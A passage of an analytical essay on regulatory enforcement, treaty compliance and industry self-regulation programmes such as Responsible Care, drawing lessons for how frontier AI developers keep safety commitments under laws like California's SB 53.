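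*Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* reports a more direct test of the formula, in which environmental managers chose between hypothetical options. Their choices were equally sensitive to the size of a fine and to its likelihood, as expected if managers multiply the two. But the attitudes of a facility's managers and staff towards environmental protection also mattered. *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, a review that also covers taxes and workplace safety, likewise concludes that enforcement deters but that deterrence can't explain all environmental behavior.

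### What inspections achieve

Regulators usually inspect the places they suspect, so a simple comparison of inspected and uninspected companies can make inspections look useless or even harmful. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) avoided much of this problem by comparing 409 California workplaces that safety officials had picked at random with 409 similar workplaces they had not picked. Injury rates fell by 9.4 percent relative to the comparison group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.1 to 17.7 percent, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The study found no evidence that the inspected employers lost sales or cut jobs.

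The US Department of Labor rated the study's causal evidence as moderate in an appraisal with the same title. The researchers did not know which firms had been in the lottery but not been selected, so they had to choose the comparison group themselves.

The same team also studied a federal program that used a lottery to choose which especially hazardous workplaces to inspect. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which supported the research, covers 13,251 workplaces. Those selected had 3 percent fewer serious injuries than those not selected over the inspection year and the next three years. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7 times in 100. This result is a better guide than the California one because the study was far larger and the comparison group was truly random. It may somewhat understate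 the effect of inspections, since inspectors skipped about a fifth of the selected workplaces and later visited about a quarter of the others. The summary estimates that each inspection prevented 0.8 serious injuries and cost the government about $3,400.

Doubling the rate of inspection at one group of industrial plants in India raised compliance only slightly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report this result in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. They worked with an environmental regulator, which had to assign the extra visits at random.

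Duflo and colleagues think that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten visits. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators. An inspector has little to correct or punish at a plant within or barely over its limits, so doubling such visits doesn't much increase the risk facing the worst polluters. The researchers simulated inspections using a model based on the experiment, and estimated that those the regulator chose to make cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. This estimate depends on how well the model describes the regulator's choices.

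The regulator still had poor information about which plants were polluting, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. A separate experiment in Gujarat tried to improve such information by reforming pollution audits. A regulator of frontier AI would have only a handful of companies to choose among, but it would face a similar problem in deciding which model, test or security measure to examine inside each one. An inspector who picked at random could easily spend a week on something harmless.

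### Why reviews of corporate crime are less encouraging

Research on corporate crime in general supports deterrence less than the environmental studies do. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 80 estimates from 58 studies of laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policies such as inspections, and combinations of these. Used alone, only regulatory policies significantly deterred companies, and not in every type of study. Combinations consistently deterred both companies and individuals.

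The difference between punishment and mixtures is smaller than it sounds. *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, an earlier review by the same team (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), gives average correlations for companies, where a positive number means that more enforcement went with less offending. The average was 0.083 for punitive sanctions (95 percent confidence interval −0.02 to 0.18) and 0.114 for mixtures (0.01 to 0.22). Only the second is statistically significant, but both effects are small and about the same size.

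CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that evaluates crime-prevention practices, rates these strategies "Ineffective" in its profile *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, which relies on the 2014 review. The evidence doesn't justify such a firm rating. For regulatory policy, the profile cites 18 estimates that on average showed no significant effect on companies. It leaves out eight other estimates from the same review that used a different measure and showed a large, significant deterrent effect.

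Many of the studies behind these averages also compare companies at a single point in time, which can hide deterrence if regulators concentrate on the worst offenders. In Shimshack and Ward's simplest analysis of paper mills, those that had received formal orders were significantly more likely to violate their limits over the following year. That association was no longer significant after the researchers allowed for some mills being persistently worse than others and made other corrections. But better methods do not always produce larger estimates of deterrence. Simpson and colleagues found that older studies, and those without statistical controls, tended to report stronger deterrent effects.

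### Penalties as reminders and reassurance

A penalty on one company can also affect others that never meant to break the rules. Thornton and colleagues chose eight serious penalties the EPA announced in the second half of 2000 and telephoned the people responsible for environmental compliance at 233 firms in the same industries and states. Only 42 percent recognized the case from their own industry, even after hearing a description of it. But 89 percent could name some enforcement action against another firm, and 63 percent said their firm had done something about its own compliance after learning of such cases.

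Most of these firms were already complying for other reasons, so Thornton and colleagues doubt that the news worked mainly as a threat. They suggest it reminded managers to check that employees were following the company's procedures, since many violations come from neglect or confusion. It also reassured firms that had spent money on compliance that their competitors could not save money by breaking the law. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, thought that 20 percent of people would obey any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would comply as long as the authorities caught the 5 percent.

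Bowles was giving an impression, and managers answering the survey may exaggerate how conscientiously they react to news. Still, if fines act as reminders, that would help explain why small fines had such an effect on the paper mills and why the effect seems to have faded. It is also less surprising that fear of sanctions did not predict improvement in the Australian nursing homes if most companies comply for other reasons.

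Frontier developers probably need reminders less than the firms in the survey, about 70 percent of which had fewer than 100 employees at the site. Reassurance could matter more to the developers. Kaplan complained of competitors "blazing ahead", and a penalty on a rival that broke the rules would ease that worry.

### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed an enforcement pyramid to help regulators decide when to persuade and when to punish. In their model, regulators should handle most problems at the base, through persuasion, warnings and requests to put things right. Each level above is harsher and used less often, up to the heaviest sanction available. A regulator starts at the bottom, moves up if the company doesn't cooperate, and comes back down when it does.

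Ayres and Braithwaite describe a tit-for-tat strategy that is "provokable but forgiving", in which a regulator punishes companies that stop cooperating and eases off when they start again. A calculating company has no reason to comply with a regulator who only persuades. A regulator who always punishes treats a company that has just corrected a mistake no better than one that is still hiding it. Tit-for-tat gives companies a reason to cooperate early, because they expect escalation if they don't, and a reason to resume cooperating after they have been punished.

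The theory implies that a heavier sanction at the top makes persuasion at the bottom more effective, so the regulator seldom has to use the sanction. Braithwaite calls such regulators "Benign Big Guns" in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* and stresses that they also need a range of lesser sanctions. A regulator with only one drastic penalty would often have to overreact or do nothing, and companies would probably notice this.

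Schell-Busey and colleagues see their finding on mixtures as similar to this approach, but it offers only modest support, because a study can count as a mixture even if no one escalated from one measure to the next. The paper-mill study seems to count against the base of the pyramid, since formal orders without fines had no detectable effect. But only 8 of the 23 authorities in that study imposed any fines for these violations. The pyramid predicts that warnings will work where companies expect something worse to follow, and an average across all 23 authorities could easily hide a difference between those places and the rest.

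Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which a company writes its own rules, a public body ratifies them, and the state enforces them if the company fails to. SB 53 resembles this, except that no public body has to approve a developer's framework. The law's penalty is also low for the top of an enforcement pyramid. If Braithwaite is right, California officials who try to persuade a developer, as they have done with OpenAI, will get further if the developer believes they could also obtain a court order or sue under broader laws.

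### Whether heavy enforcement breeds resistance

Simpson and colleagues suggest that, past a tipping point, more regulatory action may encourage companies to defy the rules. This was their explanation for why more regulation went with slightly more offending by companies in the 18 estimates that CrimeSolutions cites. They call it pure conjecture, and chance or the targeting of bad companies could explain the result just as well. *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement* raises the related question of how people react to enforcement that follows the pyramid, including whether they still support the law's content and the legislator's authority.

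The evidence from the paper mills suggests that fines do not provoke defiance. Shimshack and Ward found no sign that fined mills did worse than their neighbors in the following year. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* rejects the "big gun" idea as a general theory of social action because nonviolent resistance to regimes is twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle. This is the idea's best-known setback, but it tells us little about companies because fining a company is very different from taking up arms against a regime.

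Companies may also resist in ways that wouldn't appear in a count of violations. The nursing-home owners who reportedly made up the cost of a fine by spending less on food could have done so without breaking another rule. Simpson and colleagues mention qualitative research on "creative compliance", in which a company follows the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose.

A developer under SB 53 can do something even simpler and promise less, because it writes the rules that the state enforces. Raising the penalty or the chance of detection therefore gives it a stronger reason both to keep its promises and to make fewer of them. Anthropic filed a much thinner document than its own policy, as one would expect of a company responding to this incentive, although it may have had other reasons.

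## Why agreements last or collapse when competitors can defect

A developer that is willing to keep a safety rule may still drop it if its rivals ignore theirs. States have the same problem with treaties, because no world government can make the other signatories comply. Scholars of international relations have long studied why many treaties last anyway, and their answers are the closest thing to a theory of voluntary commitments among AI developers. The comparison is imperfect because a company, unlike a state, is subject to a government and can go out of business.

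### Usefulness, sunk costs and belief

After the Second World War, the United States sponsored many of the rules that governed trade and money among capitalist countries. Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, argued that such rules could outlast American dominance because international regimes, meaning the shared rules and procedures in some area, are easier to maintain than to create. Members keep them because they remain useful, partly as a source of information. Keohane had argued in *The demand for international regimes* (1982) that when a regime supplies good information, its members want to keep it even after the conditions that produced it have gone.

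Keohane also distinguishes cooperation from harmony, in which each party's self-interested conduct already suits the others, so nobody has to adjust. If developers all publish safety frameworks because their customers like to see them, that is harmony rather than cooperation.

A second account is path dependence, in which earlier choices make later alternatives harder to adopt. A developer that has hired evaluators, planned its releases around their tests and promised customers the results would have to undo all of this to abandon testing, even if it would never adopt the tests today. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) describes a milder version inside governments. Officials can't constantly reassess the advantages and drawbacks of every treaty, so they follow the established rule, and anyone who wants to break it has to persuade a reluctant bureaucracy. The oldest AI safety frameworks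 date only from 2023, so such commitments and habits have had little time to build up.

Members may also keep a rule because they think it is legitimate. Hurd (1999), in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, defines legitimacy as an actor's belief that a rule or institution ought to be obeyed. The belief can come from the rule's content as well as its source, so it is broader than perceived legitimacy as defined earlier. Hurd's main example is sovereignty. States largely take for granted that they shouldn't intervene in each other's territory, which is hard to explain if they comply only out of fear or self-interest. But Hurd accepts that fear, self-interest and legitimacy rarely occur alone. Hurd also accepts that it is contentious to treat a state as a single actor that can feel an obligation, a difficulty that applies to companies too.

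The accounts predict different behavior when circumstances change. Members that keep a rule because it is useful should leave the agreement soon after the benefits disappear. Members that keep it because it is hard to undo should stay longer, and leave when a merger or a new technology forces them to rebuild their procedures anyway. If members believe the rule is right, at least some of them should keep it even when leaving would be easy and profitable.

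### The repeated game

Political scientists usually model the temptation to defect as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers each decide, before every release, whether to run a full set of safety tests. If both run them, each gets a payoff of *R*. If both skip them, each gets *P*, which is lower. A developer that skips the tests while its rival runs them gets the highest payoff, *T*, and the rival gets the lowest, *S*. Each developer does better by skipping, whatever the other does, so in a single round both skip and end up worse off than if both had tested.

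Repetition can change this, because a developer that skips today may lose the other's restraint tomorrow. According to the political scientist Xinyuan Dai, the repeated prisoner's dilemma has largely shaped research on international institutions since the mid-1980s. In the simplest version, each side follows what game theorists call a grim strategy: it keeps the agreement until the other breaks it, then never cooperates again. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a developer gives to the next period relative to this one. Keeping the agreement forever is worth:

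*R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + … = *R* / (1 − δ)

Breaking it brings *T* once and *P* in every later period:

*T* + δ*P* + δ²*P* + … = *T* + δ*P* / (1 − δ)

Restraint pays if the first sum is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to:

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

The numerator is what a developer gains in the period when it cheats, and the denominator is the drop from the cheater's payoff to the payoff after cooperation collapses. With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. If *T* rises to 9, the threshold becomes 6/8, or 0.75.

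Now suppose the rival needs two periods rather than one to discover the breach. The cheater collects *T* twice before punishment starts, so the condition becomes δ² ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*). With the original payoffs, δ² must be at least 0.5, so δ must be at least about 0.71.

| Payoff from defecting alone (*T*) | Periods before the rival responds | Lowest δ that sustains restraint |
|---|---|---|
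| 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.87 |

In an AI race, *T* rises when moving first is worth more, for example because the next model could capture most of a market or speed up its maker's own research. Rivals can see a release, but they take longer to detect a skipped test or a model that a company uses internally for months before announcing it. Outside audits and reporting duties could shorten that delay, which would help sustain an agreement even if the auditor had no power to punish.

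The weight δ reflects both patience and the chance that there will be a next period. A perfectly patient developer that thinks the race has a 30 percent chance of ending each period, perhaps because one company takes a decisive lead, has a δ of 0.7. That is high enough for restraint only in the first row of the table.

In this model, a penalty reduces *T*. If a lone defector that gets 9 in the table also expected a penalty worth 4, its payoff would fall back to 5 and the threshold to 0.5. The penalty can be smaller than the gain from cheating because the defector also loses the rival's future restraint. Under the simple deterrence condition, the penalty would have to cancel the whole gain.

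### What the model leaves out

Meeting the threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each developer expects the other to skip the tests, each does best by skipping them too, however patient they are.

The grim strategy also poorly describes how parties react to a breach. The Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, deep inside its territory, although the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required such radars to be on the country's periphery and face outward. Chayes and Chayes recount that the United States argued about the radar for years, tied the issue to future arms agreements and never seriously pursued withdrawal from the treaty. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Permanent retaliation would have ended a treaty the United States still wanted.

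Retaliation may be even less attractive among AI developers. If a company answers a rival's skipped test by skipping its own, it adds to the danger the agreement was meant to reduce and hurts any other developers that kept their word. A rival that expects the company to recognize this will not take the threat of retaliation very seriously. But developers share some of the harm from a disaster, as nuclear operators do when an accident at one plant turns the public against all of them. This shared harm lowers *T* if the would-be defector thinks an accident is likely enough to matter.

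The model assumes constant payoffs, but in AI they may rise with each generation of systems. An agreement that is stable when *T* is 5 may fail when *T* reaches 9. If both developers can predict when this will happen, each has a reason to defect shortly beforehand, and therefore a reason to defect even earlier, before the other does.

Finally, the model assumes that everyone can tell a breach from compliance. OpenAI's dispute with outside critics over the wording of its Preparedness Framework shows that this assumption can be badly wrong.

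### Ambiguity and incapacity, or shallow promises

Chayes and Chayes think that states seldom break treaties out of calculated self-interest. They attribute most apparent breaches to ambiguous language, limited capacity to comply, and the time that large social or economic changes take. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, required members to report their consumption of those chemicals each year. Four years after the signing, only about half had fully complied with this requirement. Most of the others were developing countries that couldn't collect the data without help.

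If this is the usual problem, punishment is mostly the wrong remedy. Chayes and Chayes recommend better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial assistance, transparency, and persistent demands that a state justify its conduct. As its excuses run out, the state has to choose between complying and openly flouting the rule, which even powerful governments find uncomfortable. Chayes and Chayes present the general tendency to comply as a working assumption and concede that nobody can verify it statistically.

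Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high and enforcement is rare, but they dispute the inference that enforcement is unnecessary. States choose which treaties to make, and they avoid those they expect members to break. Similarly, a school orchestra that has rehearsed too little can avoid mistakes by playing easy pieces, so the number of mistakes it makes shows little about the value of rehearsing.

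Downs and colleagues say that judging compliance requires knowing a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of a trade agreement, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and value each period's benefits at 0.95 times those of the period before. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent survives if each breach brings two periods of punishment. Even the threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent, because deeper cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the treaty's benefits.

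Much of their historical evidence fits their argument, but not all of it. The SALT II treaty of 1979 limited American and Soviet missile launchers but left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the early cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. Where cooperation deepened, as in trade, enforcement also became stronger. Members of the GATT, the old trade regime, authorized sanctions only once. Its successor, the World Trade Organization, approves retaliation unless every member objects. Downs and colleagues admit that some later arms treaties made deep cuts without provisions for enforcement. They suspect that these cuts were shallower than they look, because the Soviet Union, which had built the weapons, was collapsing.

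Some breaches are also too deliberate to be explained by vague wording or a lack of capacity, the causes Chayes and Chayes favor. Under the naval treaty that the major powers signed in Washington in the 1920s, Japan and Italy both built cruisers 20 percent larger than they had announced. Those causes also explain little about breaches of the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution, whose language was clear and whose parties had adequate time to comply.

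Both sides cite the same success, the treaty rules on oil pollution from tankers. From 1954, the rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea. Inspectors could hardly check this, and discharges ran from three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 the regulators switched to requiring separate tanks for ballast water, and almost every owner complied despite the expense. Chayes and Chayes emphasize that port authorities could easily see whether a ship had the tanks. Downs and colleagues point out that the authorities could also detain a ship without them, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Because visibility and punishment improved together, the case can't show that either would have been enough alone. It does suggest that a rule outsiders can easily check is more useful than a stricter one that nobody can check.

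For AI, the argument about depth is the more useful one. Frontier developers have money and expert staff, so incapacity is a weaker excuse for them than for a poor country, except where nobody yet knows how to measure a dangerous capability. Their commitments are often ambiguous, but developers write most of the wording themselves and can choose to leave it vague. Publishing a framework was already normal practice when California made it compulsory, so near-perfect compliance with that duty would resemble early compliance with the Montreal Protocol. A promise to delay a profitable model is much deeper, so a good record on publishing gives little reason to expect developers to keep it.

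Chayes and Chayes answer the charge of shallowness by arguing that weak agreements can grow stronger. The ozone regime began in 1985 with no substantive obligations, required a 50 percent cut two years later, and by 1990 required a complete phase-out. Downs and colleagues themselves say that new ideas, technologies and prices have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. A safety test that became quick and cheap might therefore do more for compliance than a larger fine, though nobody can count on that happening before the test is needed.

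### Whether treaties change behavior

In 2022, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and their colleagues published the largest attempt to measure what treaties achieve. According to Hoffman's summary for Democracy Without Borders, they searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that estimated treaties' effects quantitatively. They pooled the results of the 82 higher-quality studies. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall.

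The team then compared the designs of the treaties outside trade and finance. Enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, were the only design choice associated with better results, while mechanisms for complaints, oversight and transparency were not. This favors Downs and colleagues over Chayes and Chayes, and is discouraging for AI rules that rely on publication. In an interview for Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, though, Poirier said trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement. Smaller negotiating groups also did better, which is mildly encouraging for an industry with only a handful of frontier developers.

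These findings warrant some caution. The reviewers tested whether treaties achieved their aims, not whether members complied. Chayes and Chayes describe whaling states that kept fully to their quotas while the whale population crashed, because the quotas were too high. To combine outcomes as different as child labor and pollution, the reviewers also converted each result to a Z-statistic, which divides an estimate by its margin of uncertainty. A large study of a small effect can therefore score higher than a small study of a large one, and the pooled figure is hard to translate into lives saved or emissions avoided.

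Even the good record of trade treaties depends on which outcome is measured. *Big Treaties, Small Effects* examines 27 agreements that the United States made under a 1934 trade law. The agreements substantially increased American imports of specific products but did not raise total imports from the partner countries.

Treaties also don't get enforcement mechanisms at random. States may accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already expect to keep, which would make sanctions look effective even if they did little. Or negotiators may add sanctions where they expect the most cheating, which would make sanctions look less effective than they are. Poirier and Hoffman say only that enforcement has the potential to improve a treaty's results.

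The timing of the effects raises a similar doubt. The review found larger effects when a treaty was signed than when states ratified it, and Hoffman reports none when it entered into force. The reviewers think negotiating and signing a treaty changes what governments consider normal. But the same pattern would appear if governments tended to sign shortly after deciding to change their policy anyway.

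That second possibility is a selection effect, and political scientists have argued about how much of treaties' apparent influence it explains. In 2005 Jana von Stein argued that treaties may mainly attract states already inclined to comply, and that earlier work by Beth Simmons had mistaken this screening for constraint. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them. They also disputed von Stein's statistical method and argued that selection bias explained little of the difference between the two sets of results.

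The logical part of their reply is right. Suppose the companies that sign a testing pledge would have tested 80 percent of their models without it and test 90 percent with it, while companies that refuse test 40 percent. Of the 50-percentage-point gap between the groups, selection accounts for 40 points and the pledge for 10. The pledge can therefore have an effect even if careful companies are more likely to sign, but that effect may be much smaller than the gap.

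### Contingent compliance

Downs and colleagues describe how international fishing limits failed because governments saw little reason to make their own fishermen obey rules that other countries' crews would probably break. Some of those governments may have been happy to overfish, while others may have been willing to protect the stocks, but only if other countries did too.

In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), the political scientist Margaret Levi called tax compliance "quasi-voluntary" because people choose to pay, but in a system that punishes those who refuse. They are willing to pay as long as they believe that the government will keep its side of the bargain and that other taxpayers will contribute their share. Punishing others who refuse matters to them chiefly because it assures them that they aren't being taken advantage of.

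The payoffs of the repeated game make the difference from ordinary deterrence clearer. A contingent complier does not want to cheat while others hold back, perhaps because its leaders would think that wrong. Its *T* might be 2 rather than 5, which is below the 3 it gets from mutual restraint. It still doesn't want to be the only one testing. If *P* is 1, *S* is 0 and *x* is its estimate of the probability that its rival will test, then even in a single round it will test when:

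3*x* ≥ 2*x* + (1 − *x*)

This requires *x* to be at least 0.5. If falling behind a reckless rival would be much worse, with *S* at −2, the developer needs to be 75 percent confident. If a credible inspection system raised its confidence from 60 to 80 percent, the developer would start testing, even though it had never feared the inspectors. Neither its acceptance of the rule nor the enforcement would have been enough alone.

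Procedural justice also matters for Levi's other condition, that the authority keep its side of the bargain. A developer that suspects officials of favoring a rival may expect them to overlook that rival's breaches. It then has less reason to believe that everyone else is complying, however strict the written rule is. Critics of the unpublished federal review framework of 2026 feared roughly this kind of favoritism.

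With more than two developers, whether a rule lasts can depend on who leaves first. Six developers might each keep a costly test only while enough of the others do. Suppose one would keep it alone, and the rest need at least one, two, three, four and five others respectively. All six can keep the test indefinitely. But if the one that would keep it alone drops it, the one that needs five others has only four and drops it too. The one that needs four then has only three, and the departures continue until nobody runs the test. If each developer instead needed only two others, the rule would survive any three departures.

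Chayes and Chayes think that treaties usually have this second kind of resilience and that scholars have exaggerated the problem of free riders. They accept that a regime may collapse once defections reach a critical mass, or after a flagrant breach by a major player. That would explain why governments pressed Japan so hard over the ivory trade in 1989. Japan had a legal right to exempt itself from a new ban, but it imported so much ivory that its exemption would have left little of the ban intact. The United States hinted at trade sanctions, other governments joined in, and Japan gave way. Almost every frontier AI developer is a major player, so a single departure could do as much damage.

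A company can also make the excuse that it would keep a safety rule if its competitors did, so Anthropic's appeal to its competitors' conduct needs checking against its own actions. A developer whose compliance really depends on its rivals' should be willing to say in advance which rivals must do what, support ways of checking that they do it, and restore its own rule once they comply. A company that drops the rule when rivals race ahead, and doesn't restore it after they slow down, probably had another reason for dropping it.

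## Industry self-regulation: programmes that failed and programmes that held

Companies that worry about competitors cutting corners can set up a joint body to write common rules and check that members follow them. American nuclear utilities did this in 1979, chemical manufacturers in 1989 and ski resorts in 2000. Most studies comparing members of the chemical and ski programmes with non-members found that members did no better, and sometimes did worse. The nuclear body has a far better reputation, though its effect is harder to test.

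### Responsible Care

During the 1980s the American public turned against the chemical industry, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of people with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output, responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a program that every member had to adopt.

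The program's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but they specified actions rather than results. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that one code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying by how much, so a company could satisfy it by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

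Some scholars expected the program to work anyway, because companies would feel embarrassed in front of their peers, adopt new values and share know-how. Others expected companies to join for the reputation without making the effort. King and Lenox add that a common badge can act as a "smoke screen", because if every company displays it, outsiders find it harder to tell which ones are dirty, and the dirty ones face less pressure to improve.

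To test these predictions, King and Lenox used a federal register of toxic emissions covering 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of those companies, 130 belonged to the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. Then, for each type of plant in each year, they estimated the emissions to expect from a plant of size *s*, based on its number of employees:

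expected emissions = α + β₁*s* + β₂*s*²

α, β₁ and β₂ are the values that best fit the plants of that type. A plant that emitted more than expected got a positive score, and a company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by size. A company improved if its score fell from one year to the next.

Large and well-known companies were more likely to be members, as were companies that polluted more than expected. Members didn't catch up with non-members, even though the dirtiest companies have the most to learn from joining. After King and Lenox allowed for size, sector and starting point, members improved more slowly than non-members, by about a ninth of a standard deviation a year. When the researchers instead compared each company with itself over time, members still did worse, but chance could explain the difference. This second comparison is a weak test because it relies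 only on companies that joined or left after 1990.

King and Lenox also compared rates of improvement before and after the program began. From 1990 on, companies outside it cut their emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than they had in the late 1980s, while members' cuts sped up by only about 2 points. One possible reason is that the program drew campaigners' and officials' attention to companies that hadn't joined. Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so members could truthfully advertise large reductions that the program may not have contributed to.

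These results are better evidence that Responsible Care failed to help than that it did harm. Members may have reported their emissions more fully than other companies, and the statistical models explain only a small part of why some companies improved more than others.

King and Lenox blame the absence of sanctions, which let companies benefit from the program's reputation without doing the work. This explanation fits the evidence, but they had no version of Responsible Care with sanctions for comparison. The codes' content is another possible cause. Because the codes set no emission levels, a company could follow them all and keep polluting, and sanctions for breaking the codes would not have applied to it.

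The programme may nevertheless have protected the industry's reputation, as its founders wanted. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major industry crisis, and less once the industry had its own self-regulatory institution. Fishermen who regulate themselves are protecting the fish they live on, whereas chemical companies were protecting a shared reputation. Their association could do that by changing either the companies' conduct or the public's opinion of it.

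### What outside certification changed

In 2002 the association announced that it would replace the codes with a management system that independent auditors would have to certify. By then, laws already covered most of what the old codes did. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that government rules covered 13 percent of the program's original activities in 1988 and 75 percent in 2002. Certification began in 2005, and every member had to have its headquarters and some of its plants audited by the end of 2007.

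If a lack of oversight had been the main problem, members should have started to do better than outsiders once certification began. The published version of *Third-Party Certification* (2019) compares 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and finds no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) follows 1,136 plants over the same years and finds no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

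The most likely explanation is that auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting goals and working towards them, but did not set the goals themselves, so a company with undemanding goals could pass. The American Chemistry Council, as the association is now called, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that auditors cover nearly 1,200 plants and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent since 2017. Without the same figure for non-members, nobody can tell whether the program contributed to this cut.

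The best evidence for the program concerns accidents before certification. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, examined 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69 percent. To separate the program's effect from differences between companies that joined and those that didn't, they used regulators' pressure over pollution, which pushed some companies to join. This method works only if that pressure didn't affect accidents in any other way, which is debatable because a company that overhauls a plant to satisfy a pollution inspector may also make it safer. When they instead compared members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

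Even the smaller figure would be an achievement, worth $180 million a year in avoided losses by the researchers' estimate. Companies also have more reason of their own to prevent explosions than to reduce legal emissions, because explosions destroy their property. Responsible Care may therefore have helped where members already wanted to improve and mainly needed to learn how.

### Ski resorts and the wider record

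The National Ski Areas Association launched Sustainable Slopes in 2000, soon after the US Forest Service had been considering tighter limits on skiing in national forests. Resorts that signed its charter promised to look after the environment. *Is Greener Whiter?* (Rivera and De Leon, 2004) examined the program's first years at ski areas in the western United States. The study found that the charter had no outside oversight, specific standards or penalties, and that participating resorts were more likely than others to score poorly on an environmental scorecard, according to High Country News' *Ski areas green image not backed by action*.

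Conservation groups compiled the scorecard, and they may have marked resorts down for things the charter never covered. A poor score also doesn't show that signing made a resort worse, since resorts with bad records had the most to gain from a green label. Rivera and De Leon suspected this motive. Grist's *New Report Blasts Ski Industry's Voluntary Environmental Program* quotes them as writing that participants seemed to expect a better reputation "without actually implementing" the program. They also criticized the Forest Service and the EPA for lending it credibility. Resorts kept joining despite the poor findings, and the National Ski Areas Association's *Sustainable Slopes* page now lists more than 200 signatories, up from 177 at the time of the study.

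The two disappointing programmes may not be representative. In their review of research on American voluntary programmes, Vidovic and colleagues cite five studies that found that these programmes reduced pollution and six, including two by members of their own team, that found no benefit or actual harm. This count is crude because it ignores each study's size and reliability. It is still informative because the six unfavourable studies cover only three programmes, all of which trusted participants to monitor themselves: Sustainable Slopes, early Responsible Care and the 33/50 Program, which the EPA ran until 1995.

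Programs with outside audits have a somewhat better record. Responsible Care modeled its certification on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. The two studies that Vidovic and colleagues consider most systematic found that ISO 14001-certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones, although other work found no such link. ISO 14001 certification is voluntary, while Responsible Care required every member to be certified. Audits may lead to more improvement at companies that already intend to improve than at those that want to keep their membership.

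### When companies that promise to police themselves do so

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined which companies keep their promises to regulate themselves. It used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act, some of which had formally made this commitment. Plants were more likely to keep it when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a history of poor compliance.

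The first two results seem to conflict, because regulators watch companies in order to catch and punish offenders. Short and Toffel argue that surveillance supports a company's own motives for behaving well, while an explicit threat undermines them. A simpler explanation is that companies that promise reform only after being threatened were less interested in reform to begin with, so the threat did not cause their reluctance. The finding about past offenders fits either explanation, and it gives reason to doubt that self-regulation will reform the worst performers.

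Monitoring also helps by reassuring companies that comply only if their competitors do. Regulators may not have to do all the monitoring. Short told Ruvinsky, in *Virtue or Else*, that activists can provide "another set of eyeballs". However, activists can see a smokestack much more easily than a company's internal records.

Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement. Their results also suggest that a government will weaken a voluntary programme if it responds to it by inspecting less.

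### The nuclear operators' institute

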